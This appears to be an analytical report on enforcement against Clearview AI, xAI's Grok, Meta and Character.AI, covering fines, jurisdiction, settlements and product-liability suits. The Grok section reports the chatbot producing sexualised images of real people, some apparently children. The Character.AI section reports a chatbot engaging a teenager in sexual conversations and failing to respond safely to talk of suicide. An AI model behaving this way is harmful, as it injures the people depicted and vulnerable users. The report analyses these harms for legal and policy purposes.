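Clearview says it does nothing that would bring it under the GDPR, and called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", Tech Monitor reported. Because it filed no objection in the Netherlands, it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The fine is therefore final, but the regulator still can't collect it.

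Clearview did appeal in the UK, arguing that it worked only for police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and for their contractors (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)). The GDPR and its UK version cover a foreign company if its data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. In October 2023 a tribunal agreed that Clearview's customer base put it beyond the regulator's power. It accepted that the law could reach abroad to cover such monitoring, but held that work for foreign governments was outside the law's subject matter (11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*).

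On 6 October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed that decision. It held that the UK regulator, the ICO, had jurisdiction, and that a private company did not escape the law just because its clients were foreign states. The lower tribunal then had to consider Clearview's other objections to the fine, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. But in December the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three years after the fine, no court had considered whether Clearview broke the law. Even if the ICO won on every point, it would still face the same problem as its Dutch counterpart.

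Clearview's argument has some merit, because photos on the web come from every country, and a company that had to obey every country's privacy law could hardly run a search engine, let alone a face database. But a person in Rotterdam can't opt out of Clearview by refusing to use it. If only a company's home country could regulate it, companies could collect everyone's data from wherever the law was weakest.

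### Going after the directors

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's managers personally. In his view, directors are already liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and deliberately let it continue. Clearview's directors would have difficulty claiming they didn't know, because five regulators had published findings against the company. The regulator would still have to establish who had that authority and when, and Ton-That stepped down as chief executive a few months after the announcement.

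A personal fine against someone in New York is as hard to collect as a corporate one, so the Austrian privacy group noyb tried criminal law. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported in October that noyb had filed a complaint under Austrian provisions that could expose executives to jail. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so. The headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* overstates this step, because a private group can ask for an investigation but only prosecutors can bring charges.

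Criminal law gives officials tools that privacy regulators lack, including arrest warrants valid across the EU. An executive who stays out of Europe may be safe, since extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, but visiting risks arrest. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. However, a government could also use such arrests to silence a foreign publisher who criticises it, so prosecutors would need to reserve them for serious and well-documented offences.

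### Victims with a share in the company

Clearview was easier to reach in American courts, but it lacked the money to pay the damages it could have owed. Illinois lets people sue a company that takes their biometric data without consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless one. At $1,000 each, awards to 225,000 successful claimants would have equaled Clearview's entire value, then about $225 million.

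In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman, approved a class settlement that gave victims a claim on 23 per cent of Clearview AI, valued at about $52 million. They get paid if Clearview lists on a stock exchange or is sold. A court-appointed official can instead sell the claim, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue for a period ending in September 2027.

More than 20 state attorneys general objected, mainly because the settlement did not restrict what Clearview did with people's faces and tied the victims' compensation to the company's success. The victims' claim would rise to about $104 million if Clearview doubled in value by signing up more police forces. But if the people who sued to get their faces out of the product won a court order to delete the database, their claim would be worth almost nothing.

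Going to trial would probably have been worse for the claimants financially. A large verdict could have bankrupted Clearview and left most of them with little, and a bankruptcy court might have sold the database to pay creditors. But a settlement can restrict a company's product as well as give claimants a share of its value. In 2022 Clearview had settled a separate Illinois case with the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private businesses in the United States, and to stop selling it to Illinois police for five years. That agreement paid victims nothing, but it changed Clearview's business more than any of the European fines did.

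### Grok's images

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. On X, the social network xAI owned, people could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites an analysis which found that more than half of 20,000 images Grok made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

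Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated this figure by extrapolating from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. Some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but if even a small fraction did, that would be a very large number of crimes.

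The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool, and says they should be prosecuted (Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The users who typed the requests bear responsibility, but Virginia, which sued in November, alleges that Grok's design led to the misuse. According to its complaint, Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI also advertised a "spicy mode" that produced explicit content. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

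| Authority | What it did in January 2026 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access conditionally on 1 February, after X promised safeguards |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January | No decision |
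| California attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | No penalty announced |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision |

xAI made its first change on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Virginia's complaint says that this "simply made that generation profitable". It also gave xAI payment details for the people making the images, which could help police find them. On 14 January the company announced that it had restricted image editing for all users, and that it would block pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear in countries where they were illegal.

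The dates make it hard to say which authority caused the changes. The first change came four days after Ofcom contacted X and one day before Indonesia's block. The second came after both blocks and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, on the same day California announced its own (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). Advertisers, journalists and angry users were also pressing the company throughout. No authority had fined it or won a court order by then, so xAI was responding to bad publicity, to the blocks or to the prospect of harsher action.

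### How much changed

California's letter gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images. Attorney General Rob Bonta acknowledged that the company had already taken some steps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI also remove the existing images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

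The restrictions had large gaps. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) notes. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were misleading, partly because users could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

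That app is also where Ofcom has the least power. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography. If someone makes an image in a private conversation with a chatbot, the Act generally doesn't apply unless the image is pornographic, and then the provider's main duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The UK's data protection regulator, which has wider powers over how companies use personal data, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day.

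On 14 October, nine months into its case against X, Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography. It had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The fault had no direct connection with Grok. The remaining case concerns illegal content on X, including intimate images and child abuse material. Ofcom must issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

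The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A failure to send one should be easier to prove than the inadequacy of a safeguard, because X either sent the document or didn't. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

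Vergnolle questions whether the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" tools was the best answer when the Commission had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. Her criticism is reasonable, but that act regulates platforms. A tool that produces the images without posting them could fall outside it, much as standalone Grok falls outside part of the British law.

American authorities turned to consumer protection law. Baltimore sued xAI in March, claiming it had promoted Grok as safe (Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026)). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the violations, and an injunction. If a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, the penalty would be $25 million. Both states relied heavily on press investigations and will have to prove what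 the companies knew.

When SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, filed for a stock market listing, it told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok came to more than €460 million, according to Clubic. That is several times Clearview's European fines, and SpaceX has far more to lose than Clearview by refusing to pay.

### Which pressure works on which company

X could lose users and advertisers in Europe, which gives it a stronger reason to negotiate with regulators than Clearview has ever had. It also has staff and offices in the EU, and serves the region through a Dublin company, X Internet Unlimited Company. Ofcom is investigating the same company. French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February 2026 and summoned Elon Musk for questioning. In July the European Commission approved X's plan to correct violations of the Digital Services Act (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action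 Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)).

Even when a company earns revenue locally, enforcement can be slow and can become political. The US government announced that it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the Commission's earlier €120 million fine against X, as reported in Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

A block works much faster. Indonesia and Malaysia could order local internet providers to stop connecting people to Grok, without a fine or xAI's cooperation. But a block also cuts off lawful users, and people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. British law lets Ofcom ask a court for a block only in the most serious cases of continuing violations, and Ofcom has said it is unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on free expression. The court can instead order payment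 companies or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, which would reduce its revenue without disconnecting its users.

Blocking also protects people only from local users. Malaysia could make it harder for Malaysians to use Grok, but somebody in Texas could still use it on a photo of a Malaysian woman. A block would be pointless against Clearview, because the Dutch complaint is that the company collects Dutch faces for customers elsewhere. Websites could try to shut out its crawlers, but that would not remove the billions of pictures it already has.

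Regulators can act against a foreign company's local customers instead of the company itself. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and Wolfsen warned that any Dutch organisation that used it would be breaking the law. These threats are credible because the customers can't move abroad. They help keep Clearview out of the European market, but they don't remove anybody from its database.

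App stores could also put pressure on AI developers. In January 2026 three US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the images. Neither company removed them that month. Removal would have stopped new downloads almost everywhere, so it could have hurt xAI more than the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks combined, but Grok's website would have stayed open. When Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app in 2020 for breaking its distribution rules, Clearview kept selling to police, who could use its service in a browser. Leaving the decision to Apple and Google also has drawbacks, because they compete with xAI and a developer they remove has fewer rights than one facing a regulator.

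Governments could make such intermediaries legally responsible. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The sites hosted manipulated images of eight of them, while others appeared on pages that advertised "nudifying" tools next to their portraits. Much of this material is on small sites, often run from abroad, which are as hard to fine as Clearview and too small for the EU's strictest platform rules. Shultz and colleagues would therefore require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Those companies have assets in Europe, and a site that can't take payments has little reason to stay online. But a payment company facing a fine would probably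 also drop lawful adult sites, because checking each one would cost more than it earns from them.

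## Meta and harm to young users: from privacy orders to the 2026 settlement

American authorities can collect money from Meta far more easily than European ones can from Clearview, because Meta has its headquarters and much of its business in the United States. But Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025 and can pay almost any fine without changing its products. The federal government penalised it heavily over privacy in 2019. In 2026 the states won larger sums over harm to teenagers, along with limits on Facebook and Instagram.

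### The privacy orders of 2012 and 2019

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of promising users control over their information and then sharing it more widely. The consent order that followed in August 2012 imposed no fine but allowed the FTC to seek penalties for a later breach. It banned further misstatements about privacy and required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. An outside assessor had to review the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

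PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired to assess its privacy controls, missed the best-known failure. A personality quiz harvested data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Trump's 2016 campaign, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Facebook learned of this in 2015, but PwC still found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017.

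In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 23 per cent of its 2018 profit. Under a new order, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify regularly that the company was complying. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and review the privacy risks of new products. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that Facebook could still collect as much data as before to target advertisements and that its executives escaped liability.

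Neither order dealt with what the apps did to teenagers. In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and Meta challenged the agency in court. In 2024 Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition software (Fox Business' *Facebook parent Meta settles Texas lawsuit for $1.4B*), but it had shut the system down in 2021.

### How the states got past Section 230

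Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post by barring courts from treating them as the "publisher or speaker" of that content. Without this protection, a website with billions of posts could be sued over any of them, and would probably delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe. But Section 230 is also a serious obstacle to suing Meta over a teenager's eating disorder if the harmful posts came from other users.

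The states therefore sued over Meta's own conduct. Meta decides whether to send a notification at two in the morning and whether to display a count of likes, whoever wrote the post. It also wrote the public statements about its safety. In October 2023, a group of states filed a federal lawsuit alleging that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use, lied about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13.

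A federal appeals court had set a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) when it allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, because Snap had designed the feature that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Meta raised Section 230 again in an appeal just before its trial with the states. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026 and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). States have since used the same approach against OpenAI.

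Design is harder to separate from content in features that select what people see. Infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, is a design choice, but people keep scrolling because of the posts. Meta can therefore reasonably argue that an order to change such a feature is partly an order about content. That argument did not prevent Meta from being found liable in New Mexico, but it greatly reduced what the judge was willing to order.

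### The New Mexico jury's count

New Mexico sued Meta separately in December 2023. On 24 March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks to young users. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million.

The jury arrived at 75,000 violations by estimating how many young people were affected, not by counting false statements. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. If each violation represents a different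 teenager, the jury thought honest warnings would have changed the behaviour of a number equal to about two-fifths of that average. If the jury counted some teenagers under more than one legal claim, the share was lower.

A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million. That amount is trivial for Meta, but thousands of individuals and school districts have similar lawsuits pending. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the later settlement with the states did not end these lawsuits. If 5,000 plaintiffs each won $4.2 million, Meta would owe $21 billion. Many would probably fail, because each has to prove that the apps caused their illness, rather than something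 else in their lives.

### A platform as a public nuisance

New Mexico avoided that problem in the second half of its case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury on 6 August. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Older nuisance cases in New Mexico concerned a polluted water supply, a smoky junk yard and a rowdy dance hall. The state had to show that Meta contributed substantially to a harm that burdened schools, hospitals and police across New Mexico, but did not have to connect Instagram with any particular child's depression.

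Meta compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court could stop the factory's emissions but not close it down. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it in ruling against Meta. In his version, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation were the pollution.

The evidence for the two kinds of pollution differed in strength. The main estimate of psychological harm came from Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He concluded that 21 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A survey taken at one time can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more, although Ward also drew on the medical literature and adjusted for other causes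 that the survey recorded. Another witness cited experiments in which people became less lonely and depressed when they cut back on social media. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively prove causation. Ward's estimate also covered all social media, not only Meta's platforms, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube or TikTok every day than Instagram.

The evidence on sexual exploitation was linked more directly to Meta's design. In an internal test in June 2019, 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, were teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that violated Meta's rules.

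Public nuisance law can be stretched to cover many kinds of harm. Cars and alcohol also put many people in hospital, and a court that applied the doctrine to every popular product that harms society would be doing the work of a legislature. Oklahoma's highest court gave much the same reason in 2021 when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Biedscheid reduced the risk of taking over the legislature's role by limiting the remedy.

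### What the judge ordered and refused

Meta has to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treating young people. New Mexico had wanted a 15-year programme that included new health centres. Judge Biedscheid cut it to five years, removed the buildings and reduced the amount to account for the harm that other social media companies had caused. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

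He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico for five years. Meta may not recommend teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected with, or let those adults message them. It must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across both apps and prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with them. The judge dismissed Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people had misused the chatbots, since the company had argued throughout the trial that teenagers constantly get round its safety tools.

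But Biedscheid declined to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, the features he found most closely connected with content. He agreed that they contributed to problematic use, but did not restrict them because of Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. Meta was also the only social media company in the case, so a restriction could have driven its users to TikTok without making them safer. He thought legislatures should make such rules for the whole industry. He refused to order strict age checks for similar reasons, and settled for measures Meta had proposed, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

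Meta had said after the March verdict that it would appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the company can't wait for the orders to expire while it appeals.

### The settlement with the other states

The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. It was a test case involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and Meta settled in the second week (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). According to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the settlement is the largest in a state consumer protection case apart from those with the tobacco industry in the 1990s. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the terms and approved them as a consent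 judgment on 26 August, the day they reached the court (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the settlement's exhibits and finds that Meta must pay at least $12.2 billion, and could pay up to $17.2 billion, in instalments until January 2035. Meta (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion. Its list of participating states includes Texas, which had brought its own case and settled for over $1 billion the same day, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Texas settlement probably explains most of the difference.

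| | New Mexico court order | Settlement with the other states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am, with some exceptions | The same, plus a block on most functions from midnight to 6am |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| Personalised feed and autoplay | No restriction | Teenagers can turn both off, and parents can require it |
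| Oversight | Meta reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor reviews compliance every year for five years |
| Duration | Five years | Ten years for most terms, five for the time limit and night block |

The settlement goes further than the New Mexico order, partly because a company can agree to changes that a court might not have the power to impose. But like the 2019 privacy order, the settlement leaves most of Meta's data collection unchanged. EPIC said more would be needed to deal with the "abusive underlying data practices".

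The time limit also has large exceptions. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, although Alabama announced the limit as a "hard cap". It applies only to users whom Meta identifies as teenagers. The settlement's accuracy targets allow an outside vendor's age check to wrongly class up to 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and allow Meta's own methods to do so for 14 per cent in the first year. Still, the default limit should affect the heaviest users, since the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent almost five hours a day on that app alone.

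Meta had to pay the first instalment by 26 September 2026. It has until late December to add mandatory pauses and an optional feed without personalised recommendations, and until late February 2027 to introduce most of the other changes. As of early December, it is therefore too soon to know whether the time limit will work.

### What depends on TikTok and YouTube

According to PPC Land, Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept a daily limit of one hour, a longer night block and similar age checks. Competitors with annual profits above $10 billion must also agree to pay the states comparable sums. If all three adopt the restrictions, Meta's own limit tightens to one hour on each app, and its time limits last ten years instead of five.

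Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us", because teenagers move between dozens of apps. That is plausible, and Biedscheid made a similar point when he refused to restrict Meta alone. The argument also suits Meta commercially. Meta would pay about $500 million a year to see its largest competitors accept the same restrictions, and their acceptance might be worth more to Meta than the payments.

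The condition also gives the states a financial interest in reaching similar settlements with TikTok and YouTube. That interest could make them more persistent, which would help if the limits protect children. But a state might also push a competitor to accept Meta's terms when another safeguard would suit that competitor's app better, because the states receive the extra money only if the terms match.

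### The independent auditor

The auditor can examine Meta's data, systems and records and question its staff, except where lawyer-client privilege applies. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor will answer to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries of its findings. Swift's *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (2026) found that Meta whistleblowers and others saw the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though nobody thought the arrangement was perfect.

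New Mexico had also asked for a monitor, but Biedscheid refused. He objected that the state had not said what the monitor would measure or what counted as compliance, so the monitor would have decided both. He preferred to write specific duties and let the state return to court if Meta failed to meet them. This approach is fairer to Meta, but New Mexico will have to find any breaches itself, relying mainly on Meta's own reports.

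PwC's failure to catch the Cambridge Analytica breach shows that appointing an outside reviewer isn't enough. The new auditor has a more precise job, because it can test whether a teenager's feed stops after two hours. It also reports to officials who have an interest in finding violations. The exception for privileged documents could become a problem if Meta passes its safety research through its lawyers. At the August hearing, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how the company was handling privilege. The annual reviews also end after five years, while most of Meta's duties last ten.

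### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty

Florida and New Mexico were the only states that did not join the August settlement. New Mexico already had its child safety judgment and was about to try a separate case over Facebook's promises about privacy and content moderation. The states that settled gave up their Cambridge Analytica claims for a combined $459 million. On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion.

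Nearly all of the difference comes from how the jury counted violations. It found 26 statements misleading and counted each one once for every person in the state who might have encountered it. That produced about 43.9 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew cut it to about $570 per violation. If the jury had counted each of New Mexico's 1.4 million active Facebook users once, the maximum penalty would have been $7 billion.

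Legal experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) say Meta has a good chance of reducing the penalty on appeal. The weakest point is that New Mexico did not have to prove that any particular person saw or relied on the statements. Eric Goldman, a law professor, also saw a lot of duplicate counting and asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" The child safety jury's method was much more defensible because it counted only young people who would have acted differently if they had known the truth.

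An appeal could take three or four years, and Meta owes 15 per cent interest during that time. On $25 billion, that is $3.75 billion a year, more than twice Meta's maximum average annual payment under the August settlement. If the courts uphold most of the penalty, New Mexico will have done far better by refusing to settle, and other states may be less willing to settle next time. If the courts cut it to the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed, New Mexico will still have won several times what all the other states received for the same scandal. Mathew has not yet decided whether to also order changes to Facebook, such as the independent monitor that New Mexico wants.

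### Deterrence or a cost of business

The payments under the August settlement look like a routine business expense for Meta. Spread over ten years, they come to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of its 2025 profit. The states also agreed to classify at least half of the money as restitution, which a company can generally deduct from its taxable income. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, deducting half of the guaranteed sum would save Meta about $1.3 billion.

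For deterrence, however, the settlement should be compared with what Meta gained from the conduct, as in Becker's formula, rather than with its total profit, most of which comes from adults. Public health researchers at Harvard estimated in 2023 that Instagram earned about $4 billion a year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. At a profit margin of 40 per cent, that is $1.6 billion in profit a year, so the settlement takes roughly Meta's profit from American teenagers on Instagram. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out the value of people who join at 13 and stay for decades. But Meta would have kept many of these users with safer features, so it gained less from the harmful features than its whole profit from teenagers.

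A company deciding in 2018 whether to keep those features would also have considered that it might never have to pay. No state had won such a case, and Section 230 seemed likely to prevent one. A company making the same decision today would have to consider two jury verdicts, a nuisance judgment and a settlement of at least $12.2 billion. The 2026 cases probably do more to deter other companies than to punish Meta, whose guaranteed payments stay the same however it behaves. The lawsuits still to come and the threat of penalties for breaking the consent judgment are what should affect Meta's future conduct.

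A one-day change in share price can't show whether a penalty will change what managers do, though some observers took rises in Meta's share price as proof that the penalties were too small. The shares rose in after-hours trading following the March verdict, and by about 2 per cent on the day of the $25 billion penalty in October. The March penalty was about 0.025 per cent of the company's market value, far too little to show up among ordinary daily movements. Investors may also have feared a worse result, and a price can rise when bad news is less bad than expected. In October they probably expected the appeal to succeed, and Meta was due to publish its quarterly results that afternoon.

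### From the first warnings to ordered change

Witnesses in New Mexico described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and some of its notifications were "addictive-like". State attorneys general began a nationwide investigation in 2021, sued in 2023 and went to trial in August 2026. Biedscheid's order came about eight years after the report, when a 13-year-old who used Instagram in 2018 would have been 21.

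Slow courts caused less than half of the delay. The states needed about three years to bring the case to trial, but three years had already passed before they began to investigate, partly because the warnings had stayed inside the company. A duty to disclose serious risks, or stronger protection for employees who reported them, could have led to an earlier investigation.

Using internal research as evidence also gives other companies a reason not to study the harm their products do. The New Mexico order addresses this problem in part by requiring Meta to keep giving outside researchers access to data, and by letting university review boards decide who qualifies. The August settlement creates a research foundation with which Meta will share data from users who consent.

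The lawsuits had some effect before any court ruled. In 2024, after the states had sued, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which had stricter default settings. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for teenagers during the litigation, and he ordered it not to weaken them for five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission.

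## Lawsuits over chatbots and harm to users: Character.AI and OpenAI

Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than it protects Meta, because their own systems write the replies, while Meta could argue that other people wrote the posts that harmed teenagers. Courts haven't settled the point. But families who sue over a death have to prove that the product harmed one particular person, which the states did not have to prove against Meta.

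### What a plaintiff has to prove

Under strict product liability, a company must pay if its defective product hurts someone, even if the company was careful. This rule covers a chatbot only if it counts as a product, and courts have usually held that ideas and information are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A chatbot also supplies words, but it is more like a machine than a book because its engineers decide how it behaves towards each user.

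The plaintiff must also show a defect, usually by describing a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted, such as a chatbot that ends the conversation when a teenager describes a plan to die. Failing to warn of a danger can also make a product defective. A negligence claim doesn't require the chatbot to be a product, but the plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have.

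Causation is usually the hardest part of these lawsuits. Judges have often treated suicide as an independent act for which nobody else is liable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death soon after a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. However, the estimate also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen such conversations.

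### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas launched it in 2021 after leaving Google. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app, many of them with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

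His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had designed the chatbots to seem human and keep children talking, that the app had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that it lacked adequate safeguards when he wrote about suicide. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects speech. It compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). American courts have rejected earlier lawsuits that blamed songs and games for suicides, partly on free speech grounds.

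Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to an Associated Press story republished by MTSU. Her decision left open whether the output is speech, though some accounts, such as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, made it sound more final.

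The free speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis of the issue "cursory" and filed a brief supporting Character.AI's attempt to obtain an early appeal (FIRE, 2025). FIRE stressed how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. If AI output had no free speech protection, a government could forbid a chatbot to criticise it. That is a serious concern, but courts can prevent such censorship without making chatbot companies immune from negligence claims. Conway avoided part of the problem by treating the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for complaints about the ideas it expressed.

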